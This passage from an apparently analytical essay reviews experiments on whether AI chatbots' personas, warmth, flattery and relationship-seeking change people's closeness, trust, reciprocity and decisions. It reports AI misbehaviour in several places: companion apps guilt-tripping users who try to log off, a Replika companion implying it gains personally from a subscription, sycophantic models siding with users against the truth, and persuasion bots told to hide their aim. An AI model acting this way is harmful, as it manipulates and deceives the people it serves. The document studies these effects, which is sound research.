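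In the first of two studies, all the students believed their partner was human. After personal questions, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 out of nine) than to the real people (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people (4.33) than to the AI's characters (3.82), but this difference was not significant.

The researchers attribute the AI's success with personal questions to self-disclosure. Its answers scored 38 on a measure of self-disclosure, compared with 32 for the human answers, and students felt closer to partners who scored higher. The AI may have scored higher because confiding is risky for a person but not for a language model, which can invent a treasured memory. But the measure only counts words such as "I", "happy" and "friend", so gushing answers may score as high as confiding ones. The comparison also used only six human partners and six invented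 ones.

In the second study, researchers told students that their partner was either an AI or a human. The answers were the same, but closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label. Students also wrote less to a supposed AI, about 182 words compared with 198. Closeness to the supposed AI still rose by about one point during the exchange, nearly as much as closeness to a supposed human. The human label therefore strengthened a feeling that also formed without it. According to the paper's title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the label did not significantly change the size of the AI's lead, so the data don't establish the "only".

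Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, found no such effect. They set up a mock matchmaking service for 307 people in Germany and Canada. Participants answered ten questions similar to those in the Fast Friends procedure, then read the answers of their supposed "perfect match", all written by ChatGPT. Believing that the match was a human rather than an AI made no significant difference to how close participants felt or how much romantic interest they had. How good and how humanlike they found the answers did predict their reactions.

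The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinert found a gap between the labels of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 307 people has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a gap that small. The tasks also differed. The students in Kleinert's study thought they were taking turns with someone, so a human label may have given them more reason to make an effort, while the matchmaking participants read a finished profile.

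Neither paper reports whether closeness made anyone more willing to do something for the partner. Kleinert's students played a game in which they could give real money to the partner and trust the partner to return a share. But 47.4 percent gave the maximum, which left little room to detect differences, and the researchers dropped the analysis. They still warn that people are far more likely to buy something or send money when a friend seems to be asking than when the request comes in an obvious scam email. That is surely true, but people ignore an obvious scam email because they know it is a scam, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much closeness adds.

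### A warm manner or a relevant argument

Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse, "You've seen what happens when a ward runs short of money, so you'll understand why this budget matters." This is friendlier than a generic sentence, and it also gives her a reason that fits her experience. If it persuades her, either the friendliness or the reason could be responsible. Two experiments from 2026 separated a chatbot's manner from how well its messages fit the user's situation.

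*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) was a study of 407 people in Britain, who considered a flood barrier for an invented city. Experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued that they had exaggerated those risks. The assistant had the same counterarguments for every participant. In some conditions it added greetings, praise and emojis, and in some it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts before and after the conversation.

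Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For some participants, it matched its style to their personality, so an extrovert might get exclamation marks and emojis. For some, it tied its arguments to their occupation, age, income and values.

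| What the researchers changed | Ratings of the AI | Stated confidence or intentions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone (flood budget) | Warmer, but no more trusted | Confidence in the experts fell 7.2 points less | No detectable change |
| Analogies from the user's background (flood budget) | More personalised, but no more trusted | Confidence in the experts fell 7.1 points less | No detectable change |
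| Style matched to personality (stocks) | Closer to the user's own style, but no more likeable or trusted | No detectable change | No closer to the AI's ranking |
| Arguments tied to the user's circumstances (stocks) | More tailored, but no more likeable or trusted | No detectable change | Closer to the AI's ranking |

The flood budget figures compare a plain assistant, which did best, with one that had only one of the two features. An assistant with both did about as well as the plain one, so warmth wasn't harmful in every combination.

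On the bus-line scale of verdicts, a warm tone by itself made the assistant less persuasive, but this result is fragile. The plausible loss ranges from less than one point to nearly 14. Warm replies were also easier to read, and once the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effect of warmth was no longer significant. They suspect that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. If so, the harm came from a particular kind of cheerfulness in a discussion of flood defences, and a calm, sympathetic assistant might have done better.

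Whatever the assistant's manner, 54 to 60 percent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. But each side of the comparison had roughly 140 such people, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point effect of warmth on decisions.

Yazan and colleagues also measured two kinds of trust. People who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, but people with more emotional trust, meaning comfort in relying on it, moved less. The researchers measured trust only after the decision, so neither kind necessarily caused the difference. Still, the pattern does not fit the idea that comfort with a chatbot translates directly into influence.

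In the stock experiment, the effect came from the relevance of the arguments. Tying them to a participant's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality raised it from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the new rankings were no closer to the AI's. The averages indicate that any effect of style matching on movement towards the AI's ranking was smaller than the effect of tailored arguments.

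The people who received tailored arguments did not like the AI more, and if anything rated it slightly less likeable on average (4.00 against 4.19 out of five). They did report feeling more influenced, so they noticed the influence and still changed their rankings. A developer who tracked only how much users liked and trusted the AI would have missed it. However, the choice was hypothetical, and tailoring did not raise participants' stated likelihood of investing in the AI's favourite, so it isn't clear that they would have invested according to their new rankings.

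Tailoring probably helped with stocks and hurt with floods because income and age affect how someone should invest, whereas a gardening analogy gives no information about the cost of a flood barrier. In both cases, tailoring changes the content of the message. A printed leaflet for nurses close to retirement could use the same arguments without a persona.

In a third experiment, reported in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç and colleagues had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, each with a different personality in its writing. Rahman and colleagues cite it as a case in which personality changed how trustworthy and competent a chatbot seemed without reliably changing donations. The pessimistic chatbots seemed less trustworthy and competent than the optimistic ones, yet people tended to give more after talking to them, perhaps because a gloomy manner suits an appeal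 about suffering.

In all three experiments, people's ratings of the chatbot and their decisions did not change together, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. The experiments don't rule out that style sometimes affects decisions. In the contest with expert debaters, too, the more humanlike AI was less persuasive.

### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

A ten-minute conversation is long enough to test the effect of a tone of voice but too short to test the effect of a friendship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing friendship in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the same language model with more or less relationship-seeking behavior. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for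 four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated British policies.

The researchers used a steering vector to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these to push the model's replies towards some trait. Here the trait covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. Adding the full vector (+1) produced the most relationship-seeking version, and subtracting it (−1) produced a cold, formal one. The three versions in between included the unaltered model (0).

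This let the researchers draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all rose as the model became warmer, peaked at a moderate dose of +0.5, and fell at +1, apparently because people found the warmest version too much. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

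The next table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Each figure is a difference in points on a 0–100 scale.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
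| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Relied on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 |

The differences are larger for how people saw the AI than for what they did with it, though the scales aren't strictly comparable. "Relied on it" is the only item here that touches on influence. It combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions with a statement about using its information or acting on its advice that week. A self-reported rise of 2.7 points on this item is weak evidence that warmth makes people follow advice. The topic mattered about three times as much. Averaged across all versions of the model, people who discussed personal matters reported 8.6 points more reliance than people who debated policy.

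One set of beliefs did change. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious or have feelings. This change did not appear after a single conversation. The finding supports the second premise of the amplification argument, about crediting an AI with feelings. But the belief is about AI, and people may have formed it from experience without the model recommending anything.

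The researchers also collected the data that would test the argument most directly. They measured support for policies before and after the debates. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked with it about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers reserved the results on influence for a separate paper, so the 2025 paper shows that a relationship-seeking AI changes attachment, but not whether people then adopt its opinions or give money when it asks.

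An AI that people return to has more opportunities to persuade them, which suggests an indirect route to influence. The 5.83-point rise in the wish for AI companionship suggests that people may return, but it concerns intentions, and a single conversation produced no detectable rise a month later. Liking alone would not have predicted the rise, since the warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to four over the month, while sadness at parting grew, and did so faster with the warm versions. People can evidently want to return to an AI that they enjoy less than they did at first.

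At the end of the experiment, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI before the researchers shut it down, and 44 percent did. People who had talked with it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked with it once. But on average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Four weeks of regular contact may create a sense of obligation, or just a habit of politeness, even when the AI does nothing to encourage it.

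### Praise is not friendship

Flattery doesn't require a persona, though it is easy to mistake for part of one. Any text can contain praise for its reader, and a spelling checker could tell every user that her essay is brilliant without seeming like anyone in particular. Friendship depends on who is speaking and on the two people's history together, and a good friend might tell her that the essay needs another draft.

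A computer needs little persona for its praise to affect people. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), the first well-known experiment on flattering computers, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work with a computer on a guessing game. The computer praised some of them, supposedly on the merits of their work. It praised others after the researchers had told them that its feedback was unrelated to their work. Both groups felt better, thought they had performed better and thought more highly of the computer than people who got neutral feedback. The experiment didn't test whether people who liked the computer more would then take its advice.

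Today's chatbots also flatter by agreeing with users. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI's tendency to praise users or side with them at the expense of the truth. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement by having 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an AI. The AI either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone, and it either shifted to their opinion or kept a balanced view.

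In Sun and Wang's study, agreement increased trust when the AI's tone was neutral and reduced it when the AI also complimented the user. Participants seem to have found agreement sincere in the first case and insincere in the second. If this holds more widely, an openly flattering chatbot is less dangerous than one that keeps agreeing with the user in a neutral tone. However, the study measured trust, and the flood experiment shows that people's decisions do not always match their level of trust.

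*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgements. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people considered a conflict with someone else and got a response from an AI that either took their side or didn't. In one of the experiments, the conflict was a real one from their own lives. Participants whose side the AI took became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

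Here liking and influence did rise together, but the liking may not have caused the influence. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to skip his brother's wedding gives him an opinion about his decision as well as a compliment, and either could influence him. The effect was no weaker when the researchers kept the content but made the delivery more neutral. This suggests that the influence came from what the AI said about the user's conduct, so a chatbot with very little persona could do the same harm.

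Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model on a standard measure of sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9 percent at the coldest setting tested to 88.6 percent at the warmest, though both settings were beyond the range used with participants. Some of the attachment people felt towards the warm versions may therefore have come from being told they were right. The same problem affects any experiment that instructs a chatbot to be friendly without checking whether it also becomes more sycophantic.

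Sycophancy is also of limited use to an operator with an agenda, because it strengthens what people already think. It can sustain a grudge or encourage a purchase someone already wants to make. To change what people think or plan to do, the AI has to disagree with them or with someone they trust. The warm assistant in the flood experiment praised people's questions to soften its arguments against the experts, but the praise didn't help.

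### What a human friend can do

Friendship between people seems to have a good deal of influence, at least over actions. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Aaron Schein and colleagues (2021) studied an app whose users texted people they knew before the 2018 American midterms to urge them to vote. They estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by about eight percentage points, though with wide uncertainty. Mass texts from campaigns typically raise it by less than one point.

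A text message is too short for much of an argument, and most recipients presumably knew about the election. The sender must therefore account for much of the difference, though not necessarily because the recipient liked her. People are more likely to open a message from someone they know than one from a campaign, and a friend also knows who is worth reminding.

The result suggests that experiments on AI personas may have missed the influence of friendship, because most of them measured opinions or hypothetical choices. Someone who already means to vote only needs encouragement to do it, without a change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap between attitudes and actions with petitions, so a persona that doesn't change beliefs might still get people to act on the beliefs they have. Personality didn't reliably change donations, which is some evidence against this, but participants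 had no prior relationship with those chatbots.

A friend's text about voting also differs from a warm stranger's because the friend may later ask whether the recipient voted, and he may not want to admit that he stayed at home. A companion app that remembers the conversation can ask too, but the question will have the same effect only if he minds disappointing the app.

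## Whether people repay a machine or keep their word to it

If a man's neighbour waters his tomatoes while he is on holiday, he owes her a favour. If she moves abroad before he can return it, he will probably stop thinking about it. But if he also told her he was giving up smoking, he may still feel foolish lighting a cigarette after she has gone, because he remembers what he said.

People feel obliged to return a favour (reciprocity) and to act in line with what they have announced (consistency). Reciprocity should depend on a partner who can benefit from repayment or feel wronged without it. Consistency should need only a prompt to make a statement, which a chatbot or a paper form can provide. A humanlike persona should therefore help an AI a good deal when it relies on reciprocity, but hardly at all when it relies on consistency.

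Experiments support only part of this prediction. People repay machines less than they repay humans, but whether a human benefits seems to matter more than how humanlike the machine is. People also break promises to machines more often than promises to humans, which suggests that their consistency depends partly on whom they are dealing with.

### Favours for a helpful computer

The best-known evidence that people return favours to a computer is Fogg and Nass's *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997). In the study, 76 people used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a second, seemingly unrelated task, they could compare as many or as few colours on a screen as they chose, supposedly to help the computer build a palette to match human vision. Half worked on the same computer as before, and half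 on an identical one.

Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who switched to another made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. After mediocre results, people who stayed made more mistakes than people who switched, which the researchers interpret as retaliation.

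This result seems to contradict the idea that reciprocity needs a humanlike persona, since the computer had hardly any, but there is also a less social explanation. A person whose computer has just done a good job may expect it to make good use of her help, and she has no such evidence about the machine next to it. The researchers showed that neither changing computers nor the quality of the search results could explain the effect alone, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, which depends on both.

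In *I’d Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of the experiment with psychology students in Utah. A computer gave the students either relevant advice about surviving in a desert or useless facts, such as how badly early flashlights sold. It then asked them to rank colours by brightness for as long as they liked. Its helpfulness made no significant difference to how many rankings they did. Among students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer.

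This weakens the original finding without refuting it. Gerritsen and colleagues didn't move anyone to a different computer, so they didn't repeat the key comparison from 1997. They also analysed only 54 students, after excluding seven who had done a very large number of rankings. The remaining totals varied so much that the margin of error on the difference between the groups was roughly six rankings either way, larger than the original experiment's gap of about five.

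### Who receives the machine's earnings

Economists measure reciprocity with games played for real money. Repaying a person makes her richer, but it's not obvious who gains when someone repays a machine. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 had told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings.

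They then varied that in an experiment with 1,198 Americans. Some participants played a dictator game, choosing between two ways of dividing money with a partner who had no say. Others played a reciprocity game, in which the partner moved first and could either decide the division or let the participant choose. Letting the participant choose was kind if the partner could have got more by deciding. The participant could then return the kindness by choosing the division that was better for the partner. Everyone made 30 rounds of choices, and one round, drawn at random, determined their pay.

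| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants had no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

The researchers also estimated how much a kind move increased the weight that participants gave to their partner's earnings, where zero means caring only about one's own money and one means caring only about the partner's. Kindness from a human raised the weight by 0.13, and the researchers found no difference when the partner was a machine earning money for a human. Reciprocity disappeared when no human would receive the machine's earnings, or when participants didn't know whether one would.

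People repaid an algorithm that made choices in a game if a real person benefited from its earnings. The algorithm didn't need to seem able to benefit itself. Telling people that the machine kept the earnings did little to make them generous, although that idea might be more persuasive if the machine were a companion app that had spent months describing its hopes.

People may also believe that nobody receives the machine's earnings partly because this makes it easier to keep more of the money. Among participants who had no information, 41.9 percent said afterwards that nobody received the earnings, compared with 18.2 percent of 150 people who read the same instructions but didn't play.

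Von Schenk and colleagues give an example of how a persona could change people's beliefs about who benefits from their payments. When they asked a new Replika companion whether to buy the premium version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT didn't make a recommendation and said it didn't benefit personally from payments. Replika's answer presents the app as someone a user can do a favour for, although the company gets the money. The researchers didn't test whether such an answer sells more subscriptions. Their results suggest that an honest statement about who profits might also sell them, at least to people who don't mind if a software company benefits.

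### Taking advantage of a trusting machine

The trust game is a particularly clear test of reciprocity because the first player gains from trusting the second only if the second reciprocates. The first player can either end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points for each player or 100 for themselves and none for the first.

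Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play this game or the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers told participants whether they were playing with a human or an AI, and described the AI as developed to care about outcomes much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as humans had in the same role.

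| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Distrust can't explain why Americans repaid the AI so rarely. As first players, they trusted it about as often as they trusted humans, and the second players already knew that it had made the risky choice. Most second players still kept the 100 points. Americans who had exploited an AI in either game also reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

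Karpus and colleagues say that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data can't establish that. Japanese second players cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with humans. The difference wasn't significant, but if the true cooperation rate with humans is 66 percent, the interval allows a rate with the AI of anywhere from about 39 to 71 percent. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger.

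They suggest that cultural beliefs about whether objects have souls or robots have emotions may be involved, but they didn't measure these beliefs. Participants in both countries read the same description of the AI, so the difference came from the people and not from the AI's persona. An experiment on American users could therefore underestimate how much people in other countries reciprocate with a machine. The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had talked with a capable chatbot.

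### Promises to a partner that talks

Researchers call the drop in cooperation with machines the machine penalty. It also occurs outside games, such as when drivers are more likely to deny right of way to a self-driving car than to a human driver. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that humanlike faces and displays of emotion have done little to reduce the penalty, whereas concealing that the partner is a machine can reduce it effectively. For this kind of influence, claiming to be human seems to matter more than having a humanlike style.

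Unlike most earlier machine partners, the ones Wang and colleagues tested in an experiment with 1,152 students in China could hold a conversation. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. In the main version, the researchers told students whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The machines were GPT-4 agents with one of three sets of instructions. Cooperative agents tried to help their partners, selfish agents pursued their own scores, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one while slightly favouring their own.

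Students cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents than with humans, and almost a full standard deviation less with selfish ones. With fair agents, the gap was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant. The researchers conclude that fair agents overcame the machine penalty, but with 144 students in each group, the data are still compatible with a penalty of about a third of a standard deviation.

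The agents differed mainly in how they behaved. Students judged the cooperative agents' messages to be better written than the fair agents'. The cooperative agents always cooperated, and many students took advantage of this, much as the Americans had in the trust game. The fair agents usually cooperated but sometimes defected, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues suggest that this resembles how people treat each other, since most of us are willing to cooperate but stop if the other side doesn't.

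Students also rated fair agents as less able to feel than humans, yet as more trustworthy and likeable. People will evidently cooperate with an AI without being convinced that it has a full inner life. That counts somewhat against the first premise of the amplification argument, at least when both sides stand to gain.

Students often agreed by message to cooperate and then defected. They broke their promises least often with human partners, more often with fair agents, still more often with cooperative agents and most often with selfish ones. Students still cooperated with fair agents as much as with humans overall, probably because they reached more agreements with the fair agents.

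If people kept promises only to be consistent with themselves, they should keep them equally often whoever the partner is. Yet they broke more promises to cooperative agents than to other people, even though those agents always kept theirs. The machine partner may not explain all of that difference, because cheating is also more tempting when the other player is certain to cooperate. Fair agents behaved more like people, and the difference with them was smaller, with a standardized effect size of about 0.2. That is perhaps the best estimate of how much less a promise counts when the partner is a machine.

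### Confidences and sympathy

When someone shares something personal, the listener may also feel that they should share something in return. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon tested whether people do the same with computers. Her computer displayed a fact about itself before asking a personal question. For example, it might display that people rarely used its full speed, then ask about the biggest disappointment in the user's life. People gave more intimate answers than when the computer only asked questions.

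By contrast, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that people disclosed less to a robot that disclosed more, although the difference was only just statistically significant. In the experiment, 50 people sorted plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm that made conversation using GPT-4o. One version of the robot revealed little about itself, while the other talked about invented experiences, including conversations with other people.

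The researchers suggest that confessions may seem out of place coming from a robot arm, and that people may not accept them as genuine. One participant ignored the robot's question about favourite colours because "I know it doesn't have a favorite color." Another worried about privacy: "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on". In Kleinert's experiment, by contrast, the AI's invented personal disclosures made students feel closer to it. The students read the answers as coming from a human or a text-based AI, and had no reason to suspect that the AI would pass on what they said.

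A chatbot can appeal for sympathy even if it has done nobody a favour. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people worked with a chatbot to label 20 pictures, and all of them knew it was an AI. It got the first 12 pictures right and the other eight wrong, then apologised and blamed its poor cooling, a dusty environment and long working hours. The researchers varied the chatbot's name and picture ("Jamie" with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002" with a robot), how much emotion it expressed and whether it used emojis.

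When the chatbot expressed emotion, people's stated willingness to help it rose from 3.76 to 4.11 out of five. A human name and emojis made no significant difference to willingness, but all three features made people's messages more comforting. The comfort was still modest. Messages were scored out of nine, and scores of up to three meant no emotional support. A typical score, converted back from the logarithms used in the analysis, was about 4.4 for a chatbot with all three features and 1.7 for one with none.

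The only behaviour that humanlike style affected in this experiment was what people typed. It might also lead them to correct a chatbot's mistakes, but the only evidence is their answer to one question about whether they would be willing to. Writing "don't worry, we all make mistakes" requires little sacrifice, and someone who writes it may still refuse to give the chatbot money.

### Guilt at the moment of leaving

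Companion apps can use guilt to keep people from logging off. De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model pose as a user of six companion apps. After a few exchanges, the model sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. They identified six manipulative tactics, including implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and continuing as if the user hadn't said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used at least one tactic.

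In controlled chats, people who had said goodbye engaged up to 14 times as much when the AI used the most effective tactics as when it gave a neutral farewell. Most people send very little after a goodbye, so even this large relative increase needn't mean a long conversation.

Some people stayed because they were curious, as they might be if a companion hinted at a secret just before they left. Others were angry at the pressure and stayed to say so. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. The same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so an operator who uses them to keep people for a few more minutes may lose customers.

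Curiosity doesn't require a persona, since a headline that withholds the crucial detail can also keep people reading. Anger at a clingy companion seems more social, but people also get angry at pop-up windows. The farewell experiments therefore show that an emotional appeal can change behaviour, but not that people felt they owed the AI anything. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might feel more guilt, as the Replika users Akbulut and colleagues describe seem to have, but a short experimental chat can't test that.

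### Small requests and spoken commitments

In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. About three-quarters agreed, compared with about one in six of those who had received no earlier request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People may have come to see themselves as supporters of road safety. They can't have agreed just to please whoever had asked first, because a stranger made the second request.

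Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian tested the technique with a customer-service chatbot in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (2021). The chatbot asked people to fill in a feedback questionnaire, after first making a much smaller request to some of them. The researchers separately varied humanlike cues such as a name, small talk and expressions of empathy. Both the small request and the humanlike cues made people more likely to agree to the questionnaire.

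The persona amplified the effect in this case. But the chatbot predates today's language models, and a name and some small talk may have added more because its conversation was limited. The favour was also very small, a few minutes spent on a questionnaire.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political action involved more consequential requests and much better chatbots. In the first, run in September 2025 with 8,000 British adults, AI models argued for one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate page and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over the control group.

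They also increased donations. Participants gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from their bonus, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. They also clicked a screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. An AI can also raise money through a direct appeal, as the contest with professional canvassers showed.

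The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies with 9,950 participants. The average effect on signing was 19.7 points. Several strategies relied on the participant's own statements or self-image, but none relied on doing the participant a favour.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
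| Concrete plans | Get people to specify when, where and how they would act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitments | Lead people from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The escalating commitments strategy uses the foot-in-the-door technique in conversation. Someone who has agreed that animals shouldn't suffer, and then that they would like to do something about it, will find it slightly embarrassing to refuse to sign. The strategy beat information by 4.4 points, but with about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly four points, so the advantage could be very small. The eight strategies differed significantly as a group, but all worked fairly well.

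Consistency may also have contributed to the other strategies' effects. Every persuasive model was instructed to get the participant to sign, so many people who received only facts may have told the AI they would sign before the form appeared. The experiment had no group that received the same arguments without the chance to reply, so it can't show how many people signed to keep their word.

Information seems a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people said they learned the most also changed attitudes the most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. Both correlations are based on only 15 conditions. Still, like the mismatch between the effects on attitudes and on signing, they suggest that what gets people to act differs from what changes their minds.

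The researchers say participants were paid to engage with an AI system, so people presumably knew what they were talking to. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. The study did not vary the AI's name, its warmth, or whether it claimed to be human. The results therefore show that an AI can get people to act without posing as a person, but not whether more people would have signed if it had a persona.

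These petitions also differ from the promises that Wang's students broke. Someone who keeps her word to the chatbot by signing helps a charity and the people or animals it serves, whereas keeping a promise in the prisoner's dilemma mainly benefited the machine. Having a human beneficiary mattered a great deal for reciprocity, and it may matter for commitments as well.

An experiment could separate what people owe to themselves from what they feel they owe to an AI. Researchers could have people pledge to exercise three times a week on a plain form, to an impersonal chatbot, or to a companion app they had used for a month. Half of each group would know that they would be asked about the pledge later, and fitness trackers would record what everyone did. If the groups kept their pledges equally often, the persona would be irrelevant to consistency. If the companion's users did better only when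 they expected it to ask, they probably didn't want to disappoint it.

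## Sincerity, lived experience and apparent consensus

A woman is wondering whether to leave a job that makes her ill. Over dinner a friend tells her, "I left mine at your age and never regretted it," and two other guests say they would leave too. Their remarks have weight because the friend means what she says and has lived through it, and because the other guests have made up their own minds. A chatbot could write all three remarks, but the text alone would not make the sincerity, the experience or the independent judgments real.

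A persona should therefore matter a great deal for these three channels, since people can hardly take words as heartfelt, or as a memory, unless the words seem to come from someone. Experiments partly support this for how people feel about a message, but far fewer have tested whether it holds for what people then believe or do.

### Taking someone's word

Philosophers disagree about why being told something is a reason to believe it. On one view, a person's words are evidence, much as a footprint is. If a colleague who is usually right about opening hours says the shop closes early, it probably does.

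*Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. On this view, known as the assurance view, the listener believes the speaker and not only the statement.

Moran draws on a contrast from the philosopher Paul Grice. A photograph of a man's wife kissing a neighbour is evidence of an affair even if someone left it on the table by accident. A drawing of the same scene gives the husband no reason to believe in the affair unless he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him. Telling is like the drawing, because it depends on the listener recognising that the speaker means to inform him and is answerable for what she says. If she turns out to be wrong, he can reproach her, which he couldn't do with a piece of evidence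 such as a footprint.

If words are evidence, a chatbot's statements are worth believing when it is usually right about such things, and readers don't need to suppose that it means them. On the assurance view, a speaker gives others a reason to believe a statement by taking responsibility for its truth. It is doubtful that today's chatbots can take responsibility for anything, so when one writes "I promise you this is safe", the promise itself gives readers very little reason to believe it.

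A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay it and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Because the assurance came from the airline, it would have been just as good from a chatbot with no name or warmth.

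In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) points out a difficulty for the assurance view. An assurance can't by itself explain why belief is reasonable, because liars and people who have no idea whether they are right also offer assurances. He argues that the listener's trust provides the reason, and he thinks trust can do the same when a belief is based on evidence.

These theories concern when people have good reason to believe what they are told, but people also believe things without good reason. The widower may act on Rosa's promise even if there is nobody to keep it. The assurance view still helps predict where a persona might add influence. A persona should add most when people can't check a claim and have only the speaker's word for it, and least when they can check the argument on the spot.

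### Kind words with a different label

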